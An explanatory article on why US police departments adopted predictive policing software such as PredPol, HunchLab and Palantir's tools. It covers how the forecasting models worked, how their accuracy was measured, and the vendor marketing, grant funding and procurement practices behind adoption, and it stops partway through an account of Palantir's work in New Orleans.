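# Why police departments adopted and then abandoned predictive policing software

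## What was predictive policing software meant to do?

Predictive policing software uses past police data to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit or suffer it. Police departments in the United States began using it in about 2011, and by 2021 most of the best-known schemes had closed. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), which records a National Academies workshop held that year, reports that the criminologist David Weisburd opened the event by acknowledging that the field lacked a precise definition. He added that people often avoid the term "predictive policing" even for tools that fit it.

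Predictive policing software was meant to help commanders decide where to send a limited number of officers the next day. *Predictive Policing* (Perry, McInnis, Price and colleagues, 2013), a guide that the research organisation RAND published for police departments, stressed that the programs estimate the risk of future events and cannot predict the events themselves. Much of the publicity was less careful about this distinction.

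### Why crime looked predictable

Crime is concentrated in small areas, which criminologists came to call hot spots. Weisburd recounts in *Hot Spots of Crime and Place‐Based Prevention* that he walked beats in Brooklyn with police officers four or five days a week for a year and saw that they spent most of their time on a few streets within each beat, because that was where the problems were. In larger cities, about 1 percent of streets account for 25 percent of the crime and about 5 percent account for half of it, according to his summary in George Mason University's *Research Focus*.

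Some of that concentration may be arithmetic. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, take up the objection that a high share of crime on a few streets can follow mechanically from how much crime a city has. If a town has 1,000 street segments and 50 robberies in a year, all of the robberies will fall on 5 percent of segments or fewer, even if they are scattered at random. For forecasting, persistence matters more than how concentrated crime is in a single year. Randomly scattered robberies would land on different streets the next year, so a map of this year's would not help predict them. Forecasting therefore relies on Weisburd's finding that hot spots stay fairly stable over time.

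The risk of crime also changes over shorter periods. Jerry Ratcliffe, a Temple University criminologist and former police officer, worked on a study of shootings in Philadelphia. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) summarises a workshop session where he said that in the two weeks after a shooting, another one within 400 feet was 33 percent more likely than expected. A map of last year's crime misses a short-term increase like that, but software could update the map every day.

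Perry and colleagues attributed both patterns largely to offenders' habit of repeating crimes that have worked for them, close to the same place and time. They thought this explanation suited robbery, burglary and theft by strangers but was weaker for vice and for violence between people who know each other.

Police departments were already used to managing by crime statistics when predictive software arrived. Much of the habit came from CompStat, which the New York Police Department introduced in the 1990s. At regular meetings, often weekly, senior officers reviewed crime trends and hot spot maps with commanders and held them accountable for bringing the figures down. Similar systems spread across the United States and abroad, according to *CompStat* (2021), a short guide from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. CompStat used records of past crimes,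 but departments that ran it had analysts who could make maps and commanders who expected to answer for them, so moving to maps of predicted crime was a small step. Perry and colleagues found that nearly every predictive method had a simpler, cheaper conventional counterpart that analysts already knew.

### Forecasts of places and forecasts of people

A place-based forecast gives locations and times but does not identify people. PredPol, the best-known product of this kind, marked boxes of about 500 by 500 feet on a map for extra patrol.

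A person-based forecast scores or ranks named people by their estimated risk of committing or suffering violence. Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people arrested in the previous four years by how likely they were to shoot someone or get shot within 18 months (Chicago Office of Inspector General, *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*, 2020). Operation LASER, a Los Angeles programme, combined patrol zones with lists of "chronic offenders".

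Perry and colleagues divided the field more finely, into forecasts of crimes, offenders and victims, and also included techniques for identifying who committed a past crime. In *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 overview from the R Street Institute, a think tank, Jillian Snider argues that these techniques are more an investigative aid than a forecast.

Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police told the 2024 workshop that person-based forecasting is much rarer than place-based forecasting. It is also more obviously troubling, because a wrong score attaches to a named person, whereas a wrong box on the map wastes an officer's hour. For this reason, Perry and colleagues thought that labelling areas raised fewer civil liberties problems, though still some. The US Supreme Court has relaxed the standard of suspicion that police need in a "high-crime area", and the guide treats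 the definition of such an area as an open question.

### The chain of assumptions

A department that relied on either kind of forecast was betting on five things at once:

1. The data are sound.
2. The forecast is accurate.
3. Officers act on it.
4. Their presence prevents crime.
5. The harm done is smaller than the gain.

A programme can fail at any of these links, which later sections examine. A police chief who felt 80 percent sure of each link, given the ones before it, should have felt only about 33 percent sure that all of them would hold.

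The data come from police records, which have gaps and quirks. Perry and colleagues give the example of burglaries that seem to peak between seven and eight in the morning, when owners and managers may simply be arriving to find damage done overnight. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, told the workshop that calls for service, arrests and reported crimes can each give a different picture, because calls depend on who phones the police and arrests depend on whom the police arrest.

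Perry and colleagues point out that an analyst can "predict" every robbery in a city by marking the entire city as a risk area. A more demanding measure of accuracy is the hit rate, the share of forecasts in which the predicted type of crime occurs at the predicted place and time. A hit rate is informative only when compared with the base rate, which is how often the event happens anyway.

Suppose a program marks 1,000 boxes on a map, each for a single shift, and burglaries follow in 20 of them. If a box picked at random has a burglary in one shift out of 1,000, that 2 percent hit rate is twenty times better than chance. But sergeants don't pick boxes at random. If a sergeant with an ordinary hot spot map would have had 18 hits, the program adds only two. Ordinary maps, which are based on past crimes, can be hard to beat. Ratcliffe cited a Swedish study in which past crimes alone predicted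 nearly as well as a wider mix of data.

When hit rates are calculated, a forecast also counts as a miss if officers go to the box and their presence scares the burglar off. The cleanest way to test a forecast is therefore to check it when nobody has acted on it.

The software was meant to get officers to act on its forecasts. Dosage is the time that officers or police cars spend in a targeted place. Los Angeles tracked it through GPS in the cars and status codes that officers typed in, according to the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. Without a dosage figure, a fall in crime is nearly impossible to interpret. Where dosage was nearly zero, the programme would have done nothing even if the forecasts were perfect.

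The link between police presence and less crime has the best support of the five. Weisburd reports strong evidence from field experiments that extra police at hot spots can reduce crime without pushing it into nearby areas. Those findings may not apply to boxes that a program picks afresh each day, and they don't show whether the program picks better locations than the old map did.

Crime also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to patrols, so a before-and-after comparison shows little about whether the forecasts work. A randomised field trial instead lets chance decide which days or districts use the forecasts. Apart from luck, any steady difference between the two groups then comes from the forecasts and what officers did with them. Ratcliffe and his colleagues ran such a trial in Philadelphia. Some areas got a marked car, some an unmarked car, some only officers who knew about the forecast,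 and the rest were policed as usual. Violent crime did not differ between them. Property crime was 31 percent lower where the marked cars went, but the difference was so small that luck is hard to rule out. Ratcliffe stressed that it amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled grids.

Nancy La Vigne, who then directed the National Institute of Justice (the US Justice Department's research agency), said at the workshop that predictive algorithms had fed a kind of hot spot policing that too often led to over-policing, to the detriment of people of colour. Her agency had funded some of the work. Ratcliffe replied to this sort of criticism that the software should be compared with what police were doing before, which was often a sergeant sending extra officers wherever he thought trouble was likely, rather than with no policing at all. This is a reasonable comparison, but it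 applies to the benefits too, so the software should be credited only with preventing crime that the sergeant's approach would not have prevented.

### Evaluations and audits

Much of the later argument depends on evaluations and audits, which are easy to confuse. Evaluators test whether the forecasts were accurate or whether the programme reduced crime, which requires a comparison. Auditors examine how a department ran the programme, including its records, its training, who had access and whether anyone followed the rules.

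In Chicago, RAND was responsible for evaluating the models, while the city's inspector general examined data quality, training and controls. The inspector general called the scores unreliable, explaining in a footnote that this meant they were not an adequate basis for operational use, rather than unreliable in the statistical sense. A model could fail that test even if it ranked people fairly well, and tidy, up-to-date scores could pass but be useless if they had no bearing on who got shot.

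For the same reason, an auditor who cannot find an effect on crime has not shown that there was none. The Los Angeles inspector general cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the available statistics because it was so hard to separate the programmes' effects from everything else that affects crime. Proper evaluations might have settled the matter, but they were scarce from the start. Very few of the practitioners whom Perry and colleagues interviewed for the 2013 guide said they had evaluated either their predictions or what the police did in response.

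### Main dates

- **2011:** Los Angeles begins using both Operation LASER and PredPol, as the local news site MyNewsLA reported. LASER starts in the Newton area in September.
- **2012:** The Chicago police begin using the first version of the Strategic Subject List.
- **March 2019:** The Los Angeles inspector general issues the audit of LASER and PredPol. The Police Commission takes it up on 12 March, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*.
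- **1 November 2019:** Chicago shuts down its risk models.
- **April 2020:** The Los Angeles police stop using PredPol.
- **End of 2023:** Geolitica, as PredPol had called itself since 2021, closes.

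## How did the software turn past crimes into forecasts?

PredPol needed the type, place and time of each crime. Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and civil rights, listed burglary, car theft, robbery, assault and drug crime among the types the product could forecast. But Jeff Brantingham, the UCLA anthropologist who co-founded the company, told the news site MeriTalk SLG that PredPol worked from reported crimes and did not track drug crimes. He said this was because drug crimes are "discretionary", meaning that the number on record depends on how hard the police look.

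The formula used no information about residents. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that it used only incidents police had on record. A burglary that nobody reported could not affect the forecast.

### From crime report to patrol map

The fullest description of the daily routine comes from Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, who ran the method in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. George Mohler and Brantingham, two of the authors, co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board. That makes the paper a good guide to how the method worked and a less independent one to how well. The Los Angeles routine went like this:

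1. Once an hour, a program on the police records server sent the type, date, time and address of each new crime to a remote server.
2. The server turned the address into map coordinates and placed the crime in one of the 500-foot boxes of a grid laid over the area.
3. At 4 a.m. the program recalculated the expected rate of crime in every box from the previous 365 days of reports.
4. It ranked the boxes and marked the top 20 in each police division, usually for each 12-hour shift.
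5. Commanders printed the map and handed it out at roll call.

The researchers chose some of these numbers for convenience. The box was the size of a city block in Foothill, the first Los Angeles division to try the method, and they used the same size everywhere else. Smaller boxes can locate crime more precisely when there is enough data, but they give officers more places to visit. The researchers also describe their choice of 365 days as subjective.

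### The aftershock formula

The calculation in step 3 comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and seismologists describe this with "self-exciting" models. Mohler, Short and colleagues found in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011) that burglaries in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles followed a similar pattern. In the days after a burglary, there were more burglaries within 200 metres than a constant rate would produce.

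The 2015 version gives each box its own rate:

**λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θ ω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))**

The sum runs over every earlier crime in the box. The symbols mean:

- **λₙ(t)** (lambda) is the rate in box n at time t, in expected crimes per day.
- **μₙ** (mu) is the background rate, which is how many crimes a day the box would have with no aftershocks.
- **tᵢ** is the time of an earlier crime, so t − tᵢ is the number of days since it happened.
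- **θ** (theta) is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off.
- **ω** (omega) is the speed at which the extra risk fades. One divided by ω is the average wait, in days, before an aftershock.

Each crime initially adds θω to the rate, and this addition then shrinks. Over all the following days it totals θ, which is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off. That number must be below 1 for the chain to die out.

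A box might have a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year. In 2011, Mohler and colleagues simulated realistic crime patterns with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. With those values, every five crimes set off one more, after ten days on average. A burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, which raises the rate to about 0.038. If nothing else happens, the rate falls to 0.030 a week after the burglary and 0.021 after 30 days. Another burglary three days ago would add 0.015, bringing today's rate to 0.053. Even then, a crime would be expected in the box only about one day in 19.

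### Estimating the values

Police reports don't identify which burglaries are aftershocks, so the program must estimate this along with μ, θ and ω. It uses a standard statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps.

The first step splits each crime between background and aftershock, in proportion to how much each contributed to the rate at that moment. If a new burglary occurred in the example box today, one day after the last, yesterday's burglary would account for 0.018 of the box's rate of 0.038. The program would therefore count the new burglary as about 47 percent aftershock and 53 percent background.

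The second step uses those fractions to recalculate the values. Theta becomes the share of all crimes credited as aftershocks, ω becomes one divided by their average delay, and a box's μ becomes its number of background crimes divided by the number of days. The new values change how the credit is divided, so the program repeats both steps until the values barely change.

In 2011 Mohler and colleagues used a more flexible version of this procedure on 5,376 burglaries. It classed 706 of them, or 13 percent, as aftershocks and the rest as background. About 63 percent of the aftershocks were at a house that had already been burgled.

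The procedure infers aftershocks from timing and place, so it can mistake unrelated crimes for aftershocks. If the street lights on a block failed for a month and several burglars took advantage, their burglaries would cluster, and the formula would treat some as aftershocks of others. The 2011 paper acknowledges that clustering caused by earlier crimes is generally difficult to separate from clustering caused by local conditions. The distinction hardly affects the ranking of boxes, because the risk is higher either way, but it matters more to a department choosing between looking for a repeat burglar and getting the lights fixed.

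### What the formula adds to last year's map

The background rate is close to a plain map of last year's crime, since a box with many crimes in the past 365 days gets a high μ. The aftershock term is the new part. On a plain yearly map, one new burglary raises a box's daily average by less than 0.003, and the increase lasts a year. The aftershock term adds 0.018 the next day, more than six times as much, and that increase then fades.

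Whether that changes the patrol map depends on the rates in other boxes. After one burglary, the example box still ranks below a box with a background rate of 0.05 and no recent crime. Two burglaries in three days put the example box ahead, at 0.053, but it falls behind again the next day if nothing more happens. The aftershock term therefore mostly reorders boxes that were already near the cutoff.

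Brantingham's sales slides, *PredPol is not a Black Box*, advertised "dynamic micro-scale predictions", but the software's predictions changed little from day to day in the Los Angeles trial. In the Southwest division, Mohler and colleagues found that 97 percent of the boxes the software marked on one day were marked again the next, and 62 percent were still there 30 days later. The human analyst, who tended to follow the latest crimes, repeated only 27 percent of boxes from one day to the next.

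Much of the software's advantage over some rival maps may also have come from using a longer history of crimes. In a 2011 test on past data, 660 of 2,627 burglaries fell in the tenth of the area marked by the aftershock model, against 547 for a hot spot map that used the previous eight weeks. Mohler and colleagues attributed the gap to the map's lack of a background rate. With the settings they found worked best for it, the map used 39 weeks. The tables in the 2015 paper compare the software with analysts and with maps of the last three or seven days. A map of the whole past year would have been a harder and fairer comparison for a buyer to ask about.

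Pittsburgh researchers Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill compared ten forecasting models on five years of data in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020). A simple average of the last 12 months of serious violent crime was the most accurate for chronic hot spots, the places that stay dangerous for years. A neural network, a more flexible kind of statistical model, was best for temporary flare-ups, and it also used emergency calls and other crimes. Violent crime may behave differently from burglary, but the result suggests that complicated software is most useful where trouble is new.

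A 2014 version of the model by Mohler, one of PredPol's designers, also gave separate weights to other types of crime that might be early signs of the one being forecast, according to *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017).

### HunchLab and risk terrain modelling

HunchLab, made by the Philadelphia company Azavea, used far more data. *HunchLab* (2014) lists as inputs past crime, recent crime nearby, bars and bus stops, places where known offenders lived or spent time, past police presence, socioeconomic indicators, weather, holidays and sporting events. The software required only the crime data.

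Azavea added other data because crime data become distorted once police act on the forecasts. If patrols prevent burglaries in a risky box, the box starts to look safe. Critics worried about a feedback loop that caused the opposite distortion, in which patrols record more crime and make the box look worse. The 2015 aftershock formula did not correct for either distortion.

HunchLab used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following a formula written in advance. In Upturn's illustration, dividing Lincoln, Nebraska, into 12,000 cells and three years into about 26,000 hours gives 312 million examples of a place and an hour, almost all of them without a crime. The program takes a random sample and builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the cell has had a crime in the past year. It builds a second tree to predict the errors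 of the first, and so on for hundreds of rounds. Too many rounds would fit chance patterns in the past data, so the program uses data it has set aside to find how many rounds forecast best. Finally, it converts the probabilities into expected numbers of crimes.

HunchLab's finished model could contain tens of thousands of rules, so nobody could check its results by hand the way an analyst with a calculator could check a PredPol rate from the dates of past crimes and the fitted values. Departments still controlled one important setting, how much each type of crime counted. Azavea's *NYPD Predictive Policing Questionnaire Response* suggests basing these weights on estimates of what each crime costs society or on the length of prison sentences.

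Risk terrain modelling, developed at Rutgers University, identifies which features of a city burglaries tend to happen near, then scores every part of the city by the features around it. Caplan, Kennedy and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Terrain Modeling for Spatial Risk Assessment*, demonstrated it on the 17,682 burglaries that Chicago recorded in 2013. They divided the city into 36,480 cells and tested 24 features, including schools, bars, laundromats and broken street lights. They tested each feature in eight forms, based on how close it was or how densely it clustered. The program kept 15 of the 24 features.

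Foreclosed properties had the largest weight. Being within 852 feet of one, about two blocks, multiplied a cell's expected burglaries by 3.99, while being near a school multiplied them by 1.39. The weights multiply together, so a cell near both had about 5.5 times the expected burglaries of a cell with none of the listed features nearby. The riskiest cell in the city had 168.6 times the risk of the least risky one. These figures describe how well the features fit the 2013 burglaries used to set the weights, so they are not a test of forecasting.

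A risk terrain map changes slowly and is little help in deciding which night to send a car. But it can mark a place as risky before any crime has happened there, which neither a hot spot map nor the aftershock formula can do. It can also suggest remedies other than patrol. Caplan and colleagues describe Chicago police working with other city agencies to improve problem buildings.

### How to score a forecast

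Vendors usually reported the share of crime that fell inside their boxes. In a test in Lewisham, a London borough, boxes covering 1.2 percent of the land contained 6.6 percent of the crime, according to Brantingham's slides. Dividing the share of crime by the share of land gives the predictive accuracy index, here 5.5. Boxes placed at random would score 1 on average.

The index works for comparing two methods in the same place, but it is misleading for comparing places. Mohler and colleagues report an index of 85 in Maidstone, in Kent, and 3.5 in Southwest Los Angeles, although the software predicted only about twice as large a share of crime in Maidstone (9.8 percent, against 4.7 percent). Maidstone's division is nearly twelve times larger, so the same 20 boxes covered a much smaller share of it.

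A buyer also needs the hit rate. Suppose a city has 2,000 boxes and four crimes a day, and the software flags 20 boxes that catch 10 percent of the crime:

| | Flagged at random | Flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of boxes flagged | 1% | 1% |
| Share of crime caught | 1% | 10% |
| Crimes in flagged boxes per day | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Crimes per flagged box per day | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The software does ten times better than chance, but a flagged box still has no crime on about 98 days out of 100. Azavea wrote to the New York police that in almost all cases a crime in a given cell was less likely than no crime. It recommended judging forecasts by how well they ranked places, and it compared HunchLab's rankings with six simple maps of past crime, covering periods from a week to a year.

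A hit rate of 2 percent is better than it sounds, because four crimes a day can fall in at most four of the 20 boxes, which limits the hit rate to 20 percent. The rate also depends on the period each forecast covers. If the software flags the same 20 boxes for each of two shifts and each shift counts separately, the hit rate falls to 1 percent.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) found that in Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than 1 percent of forecasts in the two main categories preceded a matching crime. Across all categories, the forecasts matched 34 of 336 crimes, or 10 percent. The Markup thought the second figure less useful for judging the software. But there were 23,631 forecasts for those 336 crimes, so even if each crime had been correctly forecast once, only 1.4 percent of forecasts would have been right. The share of crimes forecast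 still matters to a buyer because it limits how much the patrols can achieve.

In the example city, patrols that cut crime in the flagged boxes by a fifth would prevent 0.08 crimes a day, or 2 percent of the city's crime. Even if they prevented every crime in the boxes, the city's total would fall by only 10 percent, unless the effect spread to nearby streets. At the 2 percent rate, a year's 7,300 daily box assignments would prevent about 29 of 1,460 crimes. If crimes happened independently of one another, chance would typically move the yearly total by about 38 in either direction, which is more than the patrols would prevent.

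## Why did police departments buy it?

In March 2016, Jerry Dyer, the police chief of Fresno, California, and his deputy, Patrick Farmer, asked the city council to buy PredPol. In *Award a sole source contract for predictive policing software to PredPol, Inc* (Dyer and Farmer, 2016), they told the council that the software predicted twice as many crimes as heat maps, that Los Angeles was using it with success, and that a state grant would cover the $80,000 for the first year. They gave no estimate of how many crimes it would prevent. The council approved the purchase the same day. Other departments had similar reasons. Money was short, chiefs they respected recommended the idea, and outside funds often paid for it.

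### Budgets and a famous police chief

Police interest in forecasting grew during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2009 Charlie Beck, the new Los Angeles chief, and the analytics consultant Colleen McCue published *Predictive Policing* in the magazine Police Chief. They wrote that departments had to "do more with less". Pay was most departments' largest cost, so anything that made officers' time go further was attractive.

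That month the National Institute of Justice brought chiefs and researchers to Los Angeles for the first of two symposiums. George Gascón, then the San Francisco police chief, told them that pensions and health care had become less generous, so officers no longer stayed for 20 years, according to the institute's *Predictive Policing Symposiums*. Departments would have to manage with fewer people, and he thought forecasts would help.

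The main example was Richmond, Virginia, where random gunfire broke out every New Year's Eve. Police there looked at where and when it had happened before, and found that it was confined to certain areas and a two-hour period. In 2003 they sent officers to those areas, using 50 fewer officers and saving $15,000. Gunfire fell by 47 percent, but that figure compares one night with earlier ones, and the analysis needed no special software. Tom Casady, the chief in Lincoln, Nebraska, called it "pretty basic stuff" in the institute's journal article on the meeting, also titled *Predictive Policing*.

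At the second symposium, in June 2010, smaller departments complained that the technology was expensive and complicated, and asked how they would keep a programme going once the first grant ran out. They wanted something simple that their officers could use, and suggested that the institute pay for free, open-source programs. PredPol soon sold a simple program by subscription. *Who Benefits from the Crime?* (Benbouzid, 2016) describes how the company ran everything on remote servers, so a department needed no new machines and little analysis of its own. The company also pitched directly to chiefs, bypassing the crime analysts, who were best placed to ask how the software compared with their maps.

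The best-known promoter was William Bratton, who had introduced CompStat as New York's police commissioner and then led the Los Angeles police from 2002 to 2009. In 2008 he began working with federal agencies on whether policing could become more predictive, according to the sociologist Sarah Brayne's *Big Data Surveillance* (2017). He also encouraged his department's work with Brantingham, who later co-founded PredPol, according to *Predictive Policing*, a 2015 CityWatch article. By 2015 he was running the New York police again and had a pilot under way there. Predictive policing "used to be the future", he told City Journal, "and now it is the present".

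Crime in Los Angeles had already fallen a long way, and Beck, his successor there, was looking for something that would reduce it further. Tenner quotes him in *Predicting crimes before they are committed*: "I firmly believe predictive policing is it." The press was enthusiastic too. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Time magazine put predictive policing on its list of the 50 best inventions of 2011, when Los Angeles had barely started using it.

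Some chiefs were wary. Jim Bueermann, of Redlands, California, told the first symposium that forecasting could make the public trust the police more, but might do more harm than good if departments were unprepared.

### Federal research money

In 2009 the National Institute of Justice gave planning grants to seven police agencies: Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Shreveport, Washington, DC and the Maryland State Police. RAND got a grant to help them and evaluate the results. Two years later Chicago and Shreveport won larger grants to test their plans. A separate Justice Department programme, the Smart Policing Initiative, paid for Operation LASER in Los Angeles.

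Grant money made it easier for a chief to buy the software, because the city would lose little money if it failed. Departments competed with one another for the grants, so winning one depended on writing a good proposal. The larger grants required departments to work with researchers on an evaluation. Cities that bought a subscription out of their own budgets, or with state money as Fresno did, usually had no such requirement.

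### The wish to look objective

Brayne spent two and a half years with the Los Angeles police and interviewed 75 people there and in related agencies. She gives two explanations for why organisations adopt this kind of analysis. One is that they want to use scarce resources better. The other is that they want to look modern and well run, and they copy what others are doing whether or not anyone has shown that it works.

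Los Angeles had strong reasons of the second kind. After the beating of Rodney King and a corruption scandal in its Rampart division, the department spent 2001 to 2009 under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement with the Justice Department to reform. The decree required a data system to flag officers who might be a risk, and Brayne found that the habit of using data to make decisions spread from there. An officer told her that LASER's points system for "chronic offenders" was partly legal protection. The scores gave the unit a reason it could record for targeting someone. He said that federal rules barred targeting people by race and that the unit did not want to seem to be compiling a list of gang members.

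Beck (2013) made the same appeal publicly in the slides *The Los Angeles Predictive Policing Experiment*, which described the new approach as "evidence-based rather than heuristic", meaning that it replaced officers' rules of thumb with data. PredPol claimed to "eliminate profiling concerns", according to Science News. That promise became more valuable after the 2014 protests over the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Slides from a National Academies event list those protests among the reasons for adoption, along with the federal budget cuts of 2013.

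Departments also had reasons beyond image. One supervisor told Brayne that crime had become so low that analysts reacted to clusters of three or four incidents, when a cluster used to mean ten or twelve, and that the software kept him from overreacting to noise. Overreacting to noise is a real problem, and a formula that averages over a year of data is a sensible way to address it.

Benbouzid gives a third explanation, arguing that chiefs cared less about predicting crime than about supervising patrols. This fits the purchase documents well. PredPol took location data from police cars, and a box on its map turned from red to blue when a car first passed through and to green when the car had stayed long enough. Dyer and Farmer devoted a paragraph to this feature in their report to Fresno's council, explaining that commanders could see which zones had too little patrol and which had too much.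 Commanders could have supervised patrols this way even if the software had not chosen the boxes.

Plainfield, New Jersey, seems to have got neither benefit. Captain David Guarino said in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* that the department bought PredPol to reduce crime more effectively, but he did not think officers had used it "that often, if at all".

### What PredPol promised

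PredPol told buyers that crime had fallen where police used its software. Police Magazine's *PredPol Rolls Out Crime Prediction Technology* (September 2013) repeated the company's claim that burglaries and car thefts had fallen by 12 to 25 percent in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz. The "Proven Results" page on the company's website reported a 13 percent fall for the Foothill division of Los Angeles.

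Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) pointed out that the 13 percent drop on PredPol's chart came to about one crime a day. Over the four months that PredPol counted, that would mean roughly 800 crimes, down from 920. If crimes were independent of one another, chance would typically produce a difference of about 40, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But the technology site Motherboard found that crime fell by as much as 16 percent in some Los Angeles divisions without PredPol, and whatever reduced crime there probably reduced it in Foothill too.

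According to Techdirt's figures, burglaries in Foothill fell from 668 in 2011 to 494 in 2012, then rose to 544 in 2013. In Santa Cruz, recorded crime rose by 20 percent in 2012, the software's second year there, and dropped sharply in 2013. Anyone who credits PredPol with the declines would also have to blame it for the increases.

A company can also choose which cities to advertise. By the time Motherboard published its article, more than 60 departments used PredPol. If the software had no effect, and crime rose in half of those cities and fell in the other half, the company would still have had more than 30 success stories.

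PredPol also promised better forecasts than analysts could make. Donnie Fowler, who handled its sales talks with San Francisco, signed his emails with the claim that the predictions were "twice as accurate as those made by vet cops". Upturn traced the claim to the company's own field trial, in which 4.7 percent of crimes fell inside the software's boxes and 2.1 percent inside the analysts'. The ratio was accurate, but both methods missed more than 95 percent of crimes, and a council member who heard the claim would probably have imagined much higher numbers.

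The claim was also stronger by the time it reached Fresno. The trial's main comparison was with human analysts, but the city council heard that PredPol predicted twice as many crimes as heat maps. Benbouzid asked David Marsan, a French seismologist whose work on aftershocks had influenced PredPol's formula, to try his own model on Chicago burglaries. In his best version, aftershocks accounted for only 1.7 percent of the predicted risk, and he strongly doubted that models of this kind could beat a simple smoothed map of past crime. Marsan did not have PredPol's code, so his results are evidence about the idea behind the software rather than a test of the software itself.

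San Francisco's police department asked harder questions than most. Its chief information officer, Susan Merritt, asked whether the software could predict homicides, and Fowler conceded that it did not. By September 2013 the company was advertising forecasts of gun violence. The city had still not signed a contract that October.

### Contracts that made customers into promoters

Alhambra, near Los Angeles, paid $27,500 for PredPol's software in 2012. Its contract required city officials to give testimonials on request, refer the company to other agencies, host visitors and take part in joint press conferences and trade shows, according to an SF Weekly investigation that Techdirt quotes. Modesto got 60 percent off in return for promoting the product, Benbouzid reports. Milpitas received a discount in 2013 after it referred another agency.

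Police chiefs considering an unfamiliar product often ask a colleague who already has it. This is normally a sensible check, because a dissatisfied customer will say so. But a department with a contract like Alhambra's would have praised the product either way, so other chiefs could learn very little from its praise. Buyers also could not easily find the customers who had left. For *Dozens of Cities Have Secretly Experimented With Predictive Policing Software*, Motherboard asked the company how many active customers it had, and its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the number a "confidential internal metric". The company's 2013 slides listed San Francisco under "current and near term deployments".

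In a testimonial, Sergeant Larry Brown of Plainfield described a restaurant robbery ten feet from a PredPol prediction and wrote, "I love our successes." When The Markup asked about this, Guarino was not familiar with the incident and did not know how Brown had reached that conclusion. Plainfield officials said the department had never used the software to direct patrols.

The subscriptions were cheap by the standards of police spending. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for the second. The contracts Motherboard obtained ranged from $4,500 a year to Tacoma's $120,000 for three years. The low price was one reason departments tried the software, and one reason few tested it properly. Shreveport received a federal grant of $516,474 to try out forecasting and evaluate it, about 25 times Plainfield's first annual fee. No small department would spend that much to check a $20,000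 purchase, though 60 of them could have shared the cost. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, complained to KQED that cities fall for marketing and then "never really demand a cost benefit analysis" (KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?*).

### Ways around bids and votes

Fresno's council voted on the purchase, but the city did not seek competing bids. It used a sole-source contract, which a city can award without inviting bids when only one company sells the product. PredPol's claim to be unique was therefore both a selling point and the grounds for skipping competition. But Fresno had spent the previous two years paying another company, Public Engines, for a package that included predictive software, and had found that part less useful. The purchasing department confirmed only that PredPol was the sole source of "this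 software", which is true of almost any branded product. Savannah's council considered a sole-source deal with ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection company that had moved into forecasting, as late as December 2019 (City of Savannah's *Motion to Authorize the City Manager to Execute a Sole Source Contract* (2019)).

PredPol grew out of an informal partnership between UCLA researchers and a Los Angeles police captain, Sean Malinowski. The department tested a prototype in 2011, when there was not yet a contract to bid for. In 2013, it said in response to a records request that it had no contract with the company. By then, PredPol was sending other departments news stories about its success in Los Angeles.

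In June 2015, the New York City Police Department published a notice inviting companies to join a trial of crime forecasting, and several replied, according to a letter from the NYPD (2015) to PredPol. But under the NYPD's *Predictive Analytics Test Project Gift Agreement*, PredPol's part in the trial would be a donation. The police would supply seven years of crime complaints, with the type, time and coordinates of each.

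Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to intelligence agencies and police, supplied the Los Angeles police through a charity, the Los Angeles Police Foundation, so the deal did not go through public procurement. Its New York contract never went to the city council, and the city comptroller did not disclose it, for security reasons. Press reports revealed both arrangements and a third in New Orleans.

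### New Orleans: a gift that few people knew about

James Carville, the political strategist behind Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign, was a paid adviser to Palantir. He told Ali Winston, whose investigation appeared in The Verge and Type Investigations (2018), that bringing the company to New Orleans was "entirely my idea". Carville and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, flew in to meet the mayor, Mitch Landrieu. On 23 February 2012 Landrieu signed an agreement for free use of software that could cost other agencies millions of dollars a year.

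In exchange, the city gave Palantir crime records and other municipal data to develop its forecasting, and from January 2013 let it use the police account with a commercial database of public records. Palantir could also show other buyers the city's falling murder rate.

The software used social network analysis, which maps connections between people. When someone was shot, an analyst looked up the people linked to the victim in case files, gang records, social media, jail phone calls and field interview cards. Officers filled in these cards when they stopped people, including people they did not arrest, so a street stop could link someone to a future shooting victim. The police chief, Ronal Serpas, had made the number of cards a measure of officers' performance, and officers completed more than 70,000 in 2011 and 2012.

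Jeff Asher, a former CIA analyst, ran this work for the police from 2013 to 2015. He and his colleagues traced the connections of everyone shot in the city from 2011 to 2013 and listed about 3,900 people at highest risk, roughly 1 percent of the population. Asher told a Palantir conference in 2014 that his team could identify 30 to 40 percent of shooting victims. No independent evaluator checked the claim. It would be striking if it held for shootings after the list was made, but a list built from past victims will naturally include the people around them.

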